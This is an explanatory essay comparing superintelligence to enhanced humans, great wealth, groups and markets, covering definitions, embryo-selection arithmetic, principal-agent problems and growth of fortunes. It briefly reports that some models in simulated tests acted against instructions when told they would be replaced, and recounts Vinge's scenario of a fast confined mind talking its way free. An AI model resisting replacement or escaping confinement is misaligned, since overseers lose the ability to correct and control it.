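# Analogies for superintelligence: enhanced humans, great wealth, animal groups, companies and markets

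## What is superintelligence, and why is it described by analogy?

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. The word almost always refers to a future artificial intelligence, though an altered human brain or an extraordinarily well-organised society could also fit the definition. Nobody has built or met a superintelligence, so people reason about it by starting from things they know, such as a brilliant scientist, a billionaire, an ant colony, a large company or a stock market, and asking what would carry over to a machine. The answer depends partly on how capable a system must be to count as superintelligent, and writers have set quite different thresholds.

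### Where the bar lies

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) set the threshold for superintelligence at the cleverest individual. His ultraintelligent machine "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one. From this he derived an "intelligence explosion", in which self-improvement keeps accelerating. The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so Good did not mean the idea mainly as a warning.

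In an early paper, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted general wisdom and social skills among those fields, along with scientific creativity, so a machine that could prove theorems but not negotiate would not qualify. His 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the source of much of the present vocabulary, defines it more loosely as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This wording leaves unclear whether the comparison is with humans working alone or together, though people can do far more together than alone.

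*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, defines superintelligence by comparison with a large group of people working together. It first defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as an AI about as capable as the median human on most cognitive tasks. An ASI (artificial superintelligence) must at least reliably outperform a well-coordinated group of tens of thousands of experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and knowledge of 2010. It must also finish in perhaps a tenth of the time or less, which means doing roughly 100,000 person-years or more of expert work within a year. It must do this in virtually every domain of human activity, which excludes AlphaGo and AlphaFold, programs that outperform people at the game of Go and at predicting the shapes of proteins, respectively.

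Freezing the experts' technology at 2010 keeps the bar from rising as better tools make people more capable. It also rules out the extreme case in which the experts spend their ten years building a superintelligence and then hand it the problem. Genewein and colleagues chose the size of the group because a single AI may run as millions of copies at once, and they wanted to avoid arguing over whether that is one mind or many. They considered a stricter test, under which a superintelligence gains virtually nothing from the help of a large group of humans, but set it aside. They still expect physics and computational complexity to constrain a superintelligence, which would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent.

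A machine that could outthink every individual person would meet Good's definition. To meet DeepMind's, it would also have to outperform a group as large as a major corporation or an entire research specialty. Companies are therefore part of DeepMind's definition of superintelligence as well as a possible analogy for it.

In late 2026, there are real examples of superhuman AI performance to study, but no system has the breadth that definitions of superintelligence demand. Genewein and colleagues list recent feats of AI systems, some of which took a great deal of computing: a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow; hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch, many written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step; the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks; and the discovery of nearly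 a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, with draft repairs. In 2016, *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction for beginners, stated that no AI could pass a first-grade reading comprehension test. The feats are hand-picked, and a few are only candidate results. Genewein and colleagues judge current models superhuman in many respects but still not general enough to count as AGI, let alone ASI. Some capabilities remain beyond any model or group of AI agents (systems that act over many steps to complete a task), however much computing they use, and the automation of AI research has only just begun.

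Analogy is one of several ways to reason across that gap. Researchers can also extrapolate from present systems, though a superintelligence may be very unlike the extrapolation, or work down from a theoretical upper limit. The best-understood limit is AIXI, a mathematical agent that achieves the highest possible average performance over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks weighted more heavily. Real systems can only approximate AIXI, and a theorem about it gives little idea of how a less capable machine would behave in a laboratory or a parliament. People have used familiar comparisons to describe machines that fall between present systems and this limit.

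### Faster, more numerous, better

Bostrom distinguishes speed, collective and quality superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter on this distinction, illustrates it with a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes Bostrom's simplest example, a whole brain emulation, which is a copy of a human brain in software, running on fast hardware. At ten thousand times biological speed, it could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. Bostrom also says that a mind running at ten thousand times biological speed would watch a dropped teacup fall towards the carpet for several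 hours, though a one-metre fall would seem to last only about an hour and a quarter. A speed superintelligence can therefore be compared to an enhanced human, the same person with vastly more time to think. But the rest of the world does not speed up, so at ten thousand times biological speed the emulation would experience a month-long experiment as a wait of more than eight hundred years.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing mind or group across many general domains. It improves when it gains members or organises them better. AISafety.info's *are corporations superintelligent* gives the example of a company that designs every part of a smartphone. The job is far beyond any one employee, but the company can split it into human-sized pieces. Bostrom reserves the term for systems much more powerful than present human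 groups, so the company shows how a collective superintelligence works but isn't powerful enough to be one. Other familiar comparisons are ant colonies, bee swarms, governments and markets.

Collectives do well at parallel tasks, which many workers can share, but gain little on serial tasks, whose steps must be done in order. Even when a task looks easy to share, adding workers may help little. *Superintelligence 5* points out that someone who thinks ten times as fast finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a bit sooner than one.

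A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot. For example, Einstein invented general relativity, but AISafety.info suggests that ten thousand average physicists working together would probably have failed to, though this can't be tested. The difference between a quality superintelligence and humans can be compared to the gap between humans and other animals or, on a smaller scale, between an ordinary person and a genius.

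Great wealth matches none of these forms. Rich people can buy the thinking and labour of others, but their money does not make them think better. The comparison with a very rich person is therefore about how an advantage turns into power.

How deep the distinctions go is debatable. *Superintelligence 5* includes the suggestion that a fast mind could do anything a comparable collective could, at least as well, since it has no colleagues to keep informed. One objection is that groups contain people with different knowledge and approaches, to which one can reply that a single fast mind could try different approaches in turn. The line between speed and quality is also blurry. A person with pencil and paper can in principle carry out any computation step by step, which makes a "better" mind look like a very fast one, though the person might need longer than the age of the universe. Bostrom thinks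 the forms differ in what they can do directly but converge in what they can eventually do, because each could build the others. A digital system that ran at high speed in many copies might combine all of them. No single familiar comparison has that combination, which is one reason the literature uses so many.

### What makes an analogy hold

Philosophers call the familiar thing in an analogy the source and the unfamiliar thing the target. Stripped down, the argument runs:

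- The source has features A and B.
- The target has A.
- So the target probably has B.

Someone who wants to know whether a used car will be cheap to run might compare it with a neighbour's car that uses little fuel. If the two cars have the same engine and weight, the buyer has a real reason to expect low fuel bills, because those features affect fuel use. Sharing a colour, a radio and the number of doors gives no such reason, because these have no effect on fuel use. Even with the same engine and weight, the comparison can fail if the neighbour drives on open roads and the buyer will sit in city traffic every day. A difference like this, which directly affects the outcome being predicted, is called a disanalogy, and no number of further similarities makes up for it.

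The inference therefore holds only if A produces B. The philosopher Mary Hesse required a causal link of this kind for analogies in science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) treats her rule as a little too strict, with Benjamin Franklin as the counterexample. In 1749 Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, and predicted a thirteenth, that metal points would attract it. He knew of no causal link between the twelve and the thirteenth, but a strong correlation was enough. A later account by Paul Bartha requires only a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the predicted one, and no critical disanalogy in the target. For superintelligence, Hesse's stricter test seems safer, because nobody has a comparable list of confirmed resemblances.

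Describing superintelligence by analogy resembles Thomas Reid's argument in 1785 that other planets might support life because, like Earth, they orbit the sun, turn on an axis and in several cases have moons. John Stuart Mill appears to have rejected the argument because people knew so little about what else might matter. Susan Stebbing, a twentieth-century logician, thought it "not unplausible" because Reid claimed so little. Both reactions are reasonable, since an analogy can show that an idea deserves investigation without making it probable, which takes far more evidence. For example, in 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect he knew only from morphine. He guessed that it might share morphine's narcotic effects. The resemblance justified testing the drug, and trials on animals and then on people showed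 that it relieved pain. Analogies for superintelligence can't yet be tested in this way.

A closer resemblance does not always make an analogy stronger. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars today resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did, but ancient Mars was more likely to support life because cold hinders it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has formulated an acceptable general rule for valid inferences by analogy. We have to examine what causes what in each comparison.

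### Four different conclusions

People use these comparisons to argue about how capable a superintelligence would be, what it would want, how fast it would improve, and how it would treat humans. The feature that would have to produce the predicted result differs between these conclusions, so the same comparison can be reasonable evidence for one and worthless for another.

On capability, *Superintelligence FAQ* argues that because Einstein laid the theoretical foundation for nuclear weapons at ordinary human speed, an Einstein who worked a thousand times faster is an alarming prospect. The analogy infers faster discovery from faster thought, so it is good to the extent that thinking, rather than experiment or equipment, limits discovery.

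It is harder to draw conclusions about what a superintelligence would want. In a fable from Bostrom's book, some sparrows decide to raise an owl chick as their servant and put off the matter of taming it. The plan is dangerous because owls prey on small birds, but owls hunt because they evolved to, and a machine would not share that history. Bostrom's argument does not depend on this fable. He holds that almost any final goal can go with almost any level of intelligence. If he is right, no one can predict a superintelligence's goals from a comparison based on intelligence alone. He does think some intermediate aims are predictable, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, because they help with nearly any final goal.

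A forecast of how quickly AI will improve can depend almost entirely on how far apart the chosen scale places different levels of intelligence. *Superintelligence FAQ* invents a scale that puts a chimpanzee at 30, an average human at 100 and Einstein at 200. A computer that gains two points a year would then need fifty years to get from average to Einstein. An alternative scale, based on how little evolution had to change between chimpanzees and humans, puts the chimpanzee at 60, the average human at 98 and Einstein at 100. At the same two points a year, the computer would need one year. Neither scale is based on measurements.

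The usual analogy for how a superintelligence would treat humans is how humans treat animals. Humans are weaker and slower than lions, yet they keep lions in zoos and hunt them for sport, and *Superintelligence FAQ* suggests that a superintelligence might have the same sort of advantage over humans. This has some force as an argument about capability, though the text notes that lions would tear apart a lone human without tools. Humans dominate lions through intelligence combined with a civilisation's technology. (The reply is that a superintelligence could exploit the civilisation humans have already built.) The comparison is much weaker as an argument about treatment. Intelligence enables people both to hunt lions and to fund reserves that protect them, but their choice depends on what they want. Predicting how a superintelligence would treat humans therefore requires a premise about its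 motives, which the comparison with lions does not supply.

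## What would an enhanced human tell us about a superintelligence?

The enhanced human is closer to ordinary experience than the other familiar comparisons, because it starts with a mind that people already understand and adds more of whatever makes some people cleverer than others. Nobody has met a strongly enhanced human, so this comparison is partly imaginary too. But researchers know a fair amount about how one might come about, and they can calculate the likely gain from embryo selection.

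### Tools, implants and faster brains

The mildest route is to give people better tools. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge (1993) called this intelligence amplification and thought it "a much easier road" to superhuman ability than AI. He reasoned that humans already embody solutions to the hardest development problems, so building up from people should be easier than working out what a person is and then making a machine that is all of that. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of humans and computers, and researchers to treat the internet as a combined human and machine tool. He thought someone with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

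The workstation example also shows why tools are a weak basis for the analogy. With the machine off, the person is no cleverer than before. As the machine does more of the work, the "enhanced human" becomes an AI with a person attached, and is no longer independent evidence about what an AI would be like.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom doubts that brain–computer interfaces, which link electrodes in the brain to a computer, would change human thinking deeply. Surgery is risky. Implants for Parkinson's disease can get an immobile patient walking, but one study found that patients who had them did worse on verbal fluency and verbal memory than controls. A severely disabled patient may accept that, but a healthy person would want a large gain in return. Such a gain seems unlikely, because the retina already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, and the slow step is making sense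 of them. A faster connection would help only if most of the brain sped up as well, and a device that did most of the brain's work would be an implanted AGI. People also couldn't simply download each other's expertise, because each brain represents concepts in its own way. Two brains need a shared code to exchange ideas, which language already provides.

The simplest version of the comparison changes only the speed of thought. To argue against plans to confine a superintelligence, Vinge imagined a person locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly. Over what felt like years, the prisoner would surely think of some "helpful advice" that led to release. Vinge called such a mind weakly superhuman and thought most speculation about superintelligence rested on this model. He thought strong superhumanity would be profoundly different, and asked whether a thousand years of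 life as a very fast dog would add up to any human insight. If not, we may learn little about a better mind by imagining a faster human.

A fast human would also be hard to make, since someone would first have to copy a brain into software. Biologists mapped the connections between the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* in the mid-1980s. Bostrom noted in 2014 that they still did not know whether each connection excites or inhibits, or how strong it is, and an emulation needs both pieces of information.

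### Choosing the best of several embryos

Embryo selection is a small addition to in vitro fertilisation (IVF), which typically produces fewer than ten embryos. A laboratory takes a few cells from each embryo, reads the DNA and computes a polygenic score, which adds up the tiny estimated effects of thousands of genetic variants. The parents then pick the embryo with the highest score, without any change to its DNA. This requires knowing which variants tend to go with higher test results, but not how the genes work.

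Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated how much this could add. The expected gain over a random embryo is

gain = E(n) × s

where s is the spread (standard deviation) of predicted scores among embryos of the same parents, and E(n) is how many standard deviations the best of n random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, in expectation. Shulman and Bostrom set s at 7.5 IQ points. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post on the paper, calls this conservative, because real siblings differ with a spread of 7 to 11 points.

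One can derive 7.5 from the population figures. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 in the whole population, so its variance is 225. If common genetic variants account for half of that variance, and the variance from them is half as large among siblings as among unrelated people, then they contribute a quarter of 225, or about 56, to the variance among siblings. The square root of 56 gives a standard deviation of about 7.5.

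| Embryos to choose from | E(n) | Expected gain when s = 7.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 points |

These figures match the estimates in Bostrom's book to one decimal place. The gains level off quickly, and *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an analysis by the independent researcher Gwern Branwen, explains why. After ten embryos, the next has roughly a one in ten chance of being the best so far, but after a hundred the chance falls to about one in a hundred, and a new best usually beats the previous best by less.

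The table assumes that the laboratory knows the effect of every common variant that matters. Real scores capture only part of the genetic difference between siblings, so s shrinks. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, expected the top-scoring embryo to be only about 2.5 IQ points above the average, which implies a spread of about 2 rather than 7.5. Live Science's *Will parents soon have the power to decide how tall or intelligent* put the possible error for any one child at nearly 20 IQ points in either direction. When Karavani's team tested the method on height in 28 families, the child predicted to be tallest was the tallest in seven, according to Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work*. Branwen also accounts for losses during IVF, since the best embryo may not survive freezing and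 the second-best may fail to implant. With the scores of 2016, he put the realistic gain at 0.39 points in one group of patients and 0.68 in another.

Scores have improved since then. Advocates and critics now roughly agree on the size of the effect, which is unusual in this debate. *How to Make Superbabies*, an advocates' essay from 2025, estimates a gain of about 6 points from ten embryos. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critic's simulation, puts the upper bound for current methods at about 6.

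Companies already sell embryo screening. *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (Stein, 2026) describes one, Herasight, which tests for disease risks and for traits including IQ. Its competitor Nucleus Genomics announced a new set of models in September 2026 and advertised 14 IQ points. *Selezione genetica degli embrioni per quoziente intellettivo* (MeteoWeb, 2026) points out that this is the predicted gap between the best and worst of ten embryos, not a gain that any child receives. *AI Designer Babies?* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) explains that choosing the best of ten embryos instead of an average one gains half as much, about 7 points, or about 5 with the five embryos of a typical IVF cycle.

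Nucleus's figures are consistent with one another. A gain of 7.15 points from ten embryos implies a spread of about 4.6 points in the predicted scores, and so does the five-embryo figure. Nucleus also states that its score accounts for 19% of the variance between siblings. The square root of 0.19 is 0.44, and multiplying that by a sibling spread of 10.6 points again gives about 4.6. The claimed gain therefore depends on the 19% being accurate.

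There are reasons to be wary of that number. In *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’*, a December 2025 study, the scores explained 12% of the variance in general ability at age 25, or 15% after combining measurements from different ages. Those figures come from comparing people in different families, which normally gives stronger predictions than comparing siblings. Parents who pass on favourable variants often provide a favourable home too, so the score partly reflects the effect of the home. Comparing siblings removes that effect because they share a home. *Comparing Within- and Between-Family Polygenic Score Prediction* found predictions of IQ and school achievement about 60% weaker within families than between them. Nucleus did test its score on about 40,000 siblings, which is the right comparison, but they were all of European ancestry, IQ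 was measured with one short reasoning test, and the 19% includes an upward adjustment for that test's unreliability.

A week before the launch, the US advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it could accurately identify a couple's smartest embryo. Nucleus said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine had concluded in December 2025 that clinics should not yet use polygenic embryo screening.

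### Larger gains, and a slow clock

A single round of selection, even a perfect one, produces a moderately smarter child. Shulman and Bostrom turned to iterated embryo selection as a way to get people beyond the present human range. A laboratory would pick the highest-scoring embryos, turn their stem cells into sperm and eggs, cross these to make new embryos, and repeat. Each cycle might take six months or less, with no child born until the end. Crossing reshuffles the genetic variants, so each round has new variation to select from, and the gains level off much more slowly than when choosing once from a large batch. Bostrom estimates gains of up to 65 IQ points for five rounds of choosing 1 embryo in 10, and up to 130 for ten rounds.

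Nobody can do this in humans. Biologists had produced fertile mice from such sperm and eggs by 2014, but one expert said at the time that human use was 10 or even 50 years away. Branwen guesses that the first set of optimised embryos would cost between $1 million and $100 million, and the resulting children might be unrelated to the parents who raised them.

Gene editing would change the DNA directly. *Embryo editing for intelligence*, a set of notes that its author has since marked obsolete, says the main attraction of editing is that a clinic can edit a single embryo, while selection needs a batch to choose from. Editing could also add rare variants that neither parent carries. However, it requires knowing which variants cause higher intelligence. Selection can use a variant that predicts intelligence only because it sits near the causal one, but editing that variant would achieve nothing.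 Each correct edit also adds very little, and each carries some risk of damaging the cell. Bostrom describes a more ambitious version, in which engineers synthesise a whole genome without the hundreds of slightly harmful mutations that everyone carries. Editing the genes of adults would avoid waiting for a child to grow up, but it would mean altering a vast number of cells in a brain that has already formed.

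With any of the embryo methods, an enhanced child needs at least twenty years to become a productive adult, and laboratory advances cannot shorten that delay. Bostrom allowed five to ten years to collect the genetic data, ten for parents to take up the method, and twenty to twenty-five for the children to mature. The total is 35 to 45 years, so he expected little effect on society before the middle of the century. Shulman and Bostrom predicted effects over fifty years that were "significant (but likely not drastic)".

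### What the extra points would mean

Evidence from people who already score very high on cognitive tests suggests that even higher scores bring practical benefits. *SRG 4*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, cites a finding by Robertson and colleagues that even among students in the top 1% for quantitative ability, differences in cognitive performance predicted differences in their later careers. But this is a correlation within the human range, and careers are a loose measure of how well people think. The guide leaves open how much better someone with an IQ of 150 is at programming or genetics than someone with an IQ of 120, and whether a high IQ helps people avoid catastrophic errors, which is arguably the more important question.

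IQ stops working as a measure beyond the human range. Test-makers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so a score gives a person's rank among other people. An IQ of 190 would be the rank of about one person in a billion, or eight people alive today. Adding Bostrom's 130 points to an average score gives 230, the rank of roughly one person in 400 quadrillion, and no population is that large. The 130 points are really a count of favourable genetic variants, each weighted by a small effect that researchers measured in ordinary people, on the assumption that the effects keep adding up. Branwen lists the consequences of going that far as unclear. Giving a superintelligence an IQ of 1,000 makes even less sense, because a machine has no genetic variants to count either.

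The comparison gives better support to the claim that minds above the human range are possible. Evolution made humans much more intelligent than their ancestors without aiming to. Bostrom sees no reason why it should have stopped at the maximum, and suggests that we are "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". Genetics offers a more specific reason. The genetic variants that favour higher intelligence are scattered across the population, so probably nobody has ever carried nearly all of them, and someone who did would plausibly be more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived. This argument relies on the same assumption that the variants' effects are additive, but they need to be so only to a modest degree.

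An enhanced human tells us less about how far above the human range a machine could go, because the person still has one body in one place, sleeps, and grows old. A participant in the *SRG 4* discussion replaced "machine" with "person" in Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. In this version, improving people is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent person could produce still better people. One reply was that even someone far above John von Neumann, perhaps the quickest mathematician of the twentieth century, would lack the time and memory to be expert in every field at once. This is a fair objection for a person but a weak one for a machine that can run many copies, each studying a different field. Another participant imagined a wasp far cleverer than all other wasps, which still could not build a simple computer, let alone a better wasp. That objection applies to machines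 too, since a machine could be far ahead of other machines and still be unable to make a better one.

The comparison is close to useless for predicting a superintelligence's motives. An enhanced person would still have human drives such as hunger, affection and a wish for status, and would have grown up among other people. We can therefore guess what they might want from what we know about people. Selection for test scores leaves most of these drives in place, but a machine would have them only if its makers or its training put them there. Stories about a benevolent genius and stories about a power-hungry one both rely on human motives.

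### Is there a scale to be higher on?

The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) argues in *The AI Cargo Cult* that intelligence is a bundle of many abilities, each with its own range, so it is meaningless to call something "above" humans or "smarter than humans". His example is that no existing measurement could rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel remembers where it hid several thousand acorns, which no human could, but is dim in other ways.

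He adds that engineering always involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will lose to specialists at each particular thing. Industrial machines collectively beat people at every physical feat, but no single machine beats an average person at all of them. Human thought also depends on the whole body, including the nerves of the gut, so a mind in silicon would be alien rather than superior. Thinking is also only part of discovery, so even physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would need a particle collider to learn anything new about particles.

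Kelly is right that intelligence is not a single ladder. Psychologists can speak of general ability in humans because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. But that pattern describes differences within one species, so we can't use it to place an octopus on the same scale. His argument is a good reason to distrust any graph that puts a mouse, Einstein and a machine on a single line.

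"Smarter than humans" can be meaningful even if intelligence has no single scale. Someone who beats a rival at chess, physics, negotiation and cookery is better at all four, and we can say so without converting them to a common unit. The definitions of superintelligence in use work the same way. They require superiority at nearly every task rather than a high total score, so a machine could fall short at a few tasks and still qualify. The remaining objection is that no single system could be that broad. Physical machines do face this trade-off, since none can be both a crane and a racing bicycle. The trade-off is less obvious for software, because one computer can store many specialised programs and run whichever it needs. Kelly himself expects AIs to combine many modes of thought into complex "societies of mind", and a society that covered enough of them would meet the definition whether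 or not anyone called it one mind. Current models still lack that breadth, but whether their successors must lack it too is an empirical question that Kelly's argument from trade-offs does not settle.

The reply doesn't refute Kelly's point about experiments. The need to run them limits how fast a superintelligence could learn about cells or particles, though he accepts that such a machine would speed up science.

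### Should people enhance themselves first?

If cleverer humans are possible, perhaps they should come before cleverer machines. One contributor to the *SRG 4* discussion proposed that extreme enhancement could produce people able to solve the problems that threaten human survival, including AI. This is attractive because enhanced people would keep their human drives, so nobody would have to specify human values from scratch. Kian Sadeghi, who founded Nucleus, has used the idea commercially, launching the company's new models with the line "AI is rapidly getting smarter. Now, humanity can too."

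The first objection is that enhancement is slow, since a child conceived in 2026 won't turn twenty until 2046. Embryo selection is available today only to IVF patients, and its seller claims a gain of about 7 IQ points. Bostrom thought that even an 11.5-point gain would be socially negligible for a generation if it were used in about one birth in 400. At such low uptake, he expected a real change among scientists only from iterated embryo selection, which does not exist yet.

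Enhancement might also bring superintelligence sooner, because some of the enhanced people would work on AI. Bostrom presents this as likely, and asks readers to imagine how the field would progress if the average person were Alan Turing's equal. Another participant in the *SRG 4* discussion objected that smarter people can also have more dangerous ideas. Human drives are only partly reassuring here, because they include ambition and rivalry.

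Vinge's amplification avoids the wait for children to grow up, and some participants in the discussion preferred it. They argued that a team of people with steadily better but still limited AI might stay ahead of any machine working alone and keep AI development under control. The reply was that most of the superintelligence in such a team would come from the AI.

The biological proposal therefore works only if AI developers hold back for decades. Vinge thought they would not, because each advance gives such a large advantage that banning it in one place only ensures that someone else achieves it first. If he was wrong and governments could enforce such a pause, they would already have a way to control AI development, and enhancing humans would be one possible use of the time.

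## Does great wealth show how a superintelligence could gain power?

Unlike an enhanced human, a billionaire usually doesn't have a better mind than other people, but can pay thousands of them to work toward a single aim. The billionaire can also outbid rivals for engineers and lawyers, fund many projects at once, and survive failures that would ruin a smaller competitor. A superintelligence might gain similar advantages by using copies of itself or money it had earned.

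Great wealth doesn't guarantee success. Jeff Bezos, already a billionaire, founded the rocket company Blue Origin in 2000, two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX. Blue Origin had far more money for most of its history, but SpaceX still pulled well ahead. Hiring is the hard part, because people struggle to recognise talents they lack, talented people are scarce, and the best engineers often care more about the project than the pay.

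### Hired minds have their own aims

Once hired, people may not do what their employer wants. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. The principal is the person who wants something done, and the agent is whoever does it on the principal's behalf. *Agency Theory* (Zhang and Papagiannidis, 2025) traces the problem to differing goals combined with unequal information. If the two parties wanted the same thing, what the agent knew or did in private would matter much less, and if the principal could see everything, the agent could not get away with much.

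The missing information can concern what the agent is like (an applicant who exaggerates his skills) or what the agent does (an employee who slacks off when nobody is looking). *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) illustrates hidden effort with a gold mine. A good find is worth $2,000 and a bad one $500. Hard work raises the chance of a good find from one in three to two in three, but the employer can't see how hard the miner works. A miner on a fixed wage gains nothing by working hard, so the employer pays as little as possible, which is zero in this simplified case, and expects a profit of $1,000. If the employer instead pays $100 for a good find and nothing for a bad one, hard work raises the miner's expected pay by about $33. If that is enough to make the effort worthwhile, he works hard, and the employer's expected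 profit rises to about $1,433.

The bonus only partly solves the problem. Suppose the effort costs the miner exactly that $33. An employer who could watch him would pay $33 for it, but this employer pays $67 on average. The difference is an agency rent, which the miner collects only because nobody can see what he is doing. A billionaire pays rents like this throughout a large organisation, and also pays managers to limit them, but those managers have their own aims.

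Rauba and colleagues argue that an AI can face the same problem when it assigns work to other AIs. Each assistant works from its own context window, the limited text a model can take in at once, so it has information its supervisor lacks. Its reasoning may stay hidden, and nobody can simply determine its aims by inspecting the numbers that make up the model. In simulated tests, some models have acted against their instructions when they learned they were about to be replaced.

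An AI that directed copies of itself would avoid part of this problem. It would already know the copies' abilities, so they couldn't exaggerate them. It still couldn't watch everything they did, but this would matter only if their aims differed from its own. Whether they differ depends on what the aims are about. Copies that all want a disease cured share an aim, but copies that each want to keep running, or to get a high score on their own task, are rivals, much as identical twins can both want the whole inheritance. Being copies is therefore not enough to make them loyal, but a superintelligence whose aim was one its copies would share could command a more loyal workforce than any billionaire can hire.

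### Was Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived?

Even a perfectly loyal workforce might not bring power if power depends mainly on something other than thinking. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) describes a conversation in which he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person pointed out that this would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. By the same standard, Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived. Patel accepts that he had in effect defined intelligence as power.

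He could have switched to a narrower definition, such as skill with abstract concepts, but the most powerful people are not the best at that. "The physicists are not running the world," he says. On his account, power comes from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the US government as legitimate, and that government gives its president a lot of authority. Games like Go and Diplomacy are misleading here because they reward strategic reasoning and leave out most of the other things that bring power.

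Patel thinks intelligence matters much more for groups than for individuals. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who has argued that IQ is only modestly correlated with individual income but strongly correlated with how well nations do. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but Britain, which had many inventors like him, built a global empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in normal capitalist ways, rather than one AI to outthink the world. He claims that training models to be good at tasks like coding does not make them much better at gaining power, though he does not deny that an AI could seek it.

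The Stalin example refutes the definition as Patel first gave it, but the definition is easy to repair by comparing what people would achieve from the same starting position. Someone else in Stalin's office would have had much of his power, so his achievements are poor evidence of how well he thought. Patel's main point still holds after this repair, because office and trust still explain much of the difference in power between people.

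A weak correlation between intelligence and power among people doesn't show that intelligence matters little. A reader of Patel's essay asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president, and argued that extreme power also selects for charisma, ambition and a taste for risk, but that intelligence still matters a lot. Similarly, height helps in basketball, but among professionals a few extra centimetres do little to predict who is best, because nearly all of them are very tall. Powerful people, and humans in general, cover only a small part of the possible range of intelligence, so we can infer little from a weak correlation within that range about a machine far outside it.

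Another reader replied that human leaders need collaborators because no one person has every ability. An AI could in principle combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people, and run as thousands of cooperating copies. This is a good reply to the claim that power requires winning over many people, but only once machines can also do most physical work. Until then, a superintelligence would need people to run the power stations and the courts, and Patel is right that it would need their trust or at least their obedience.

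### How a small fortune could become half the world

Patel's automated firms would gain power by growing faster than their competitors, which takes no scheming at all. Suppose an owner, human or AI, holds 0.1% of the world's wealth and increases it by 30% a year, while everyone else's grows by 3%. The easiest way to follow this is through the odds, meaning the owner's wealth divided by everyone else's. They start at 1 to 999. Each year the top of that fraction grows by a factor of 1.30 and the bottom by 1.03, so

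odds after t years = starting odds × ((1 + g) / (1 + r))^t

where g is the owner's growth rate and r is everyone else's. Here the odds multiply by 1.30/1.03, or about 1.26, each year. The owner holds half the world's wealth when the odds reach 1 to 1, which means multiplying them by 999. That takes ln(999) / ln(1.26), or about 30 years. If the owner's wealth doubles every year, it takes about 10.

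| Years | Owner's share at 30% growth | Owner's share when doubling yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 43% |
| 20 | 9.5% | 99.8% |
| 30 | 52% | over 99.9% |

At 30% growth, the owner is still at only 1% after a decade, so others might see no reason to interfere until much later.

An ordinary tax would delay this but not prevent it. If governments took half of the owner's gains every year, the fortune's growth would fall to 15% a year and the owner would reach half of the world's wealth in about 63 years. Governments would have to take 90% of the gains to hold the share at 0.1%. Expropriation would be far more effective, because wealth is a legal claim that a government can cancel unless the owner is already too strong for it. Returns would probably also fall as the fortune grew, because an owner with half of the world's wealth has to invest in nearly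 everything, not just the best opportunities. Without a tax or falling returns, total wealth would by then be growing at more than 16% a year, which would require enough energy, land and customers to support it.

Rivals can also copy whatever makes the owner grow so fast, which raises r. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, an essay about nations after AGI, finds this a fairly convincing objection to the idea that an early leader would end up with almost everything. The essay still considers it quite plausible that the United States could exceed half of world output. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would take the US to about 70%. The US already produces roughly a quarter of world output, so its share can't rise eightfold, but the ratio of its output to the rest of the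 world's could rise from 1:3 to 8:3, which would give it a share of about 73%.

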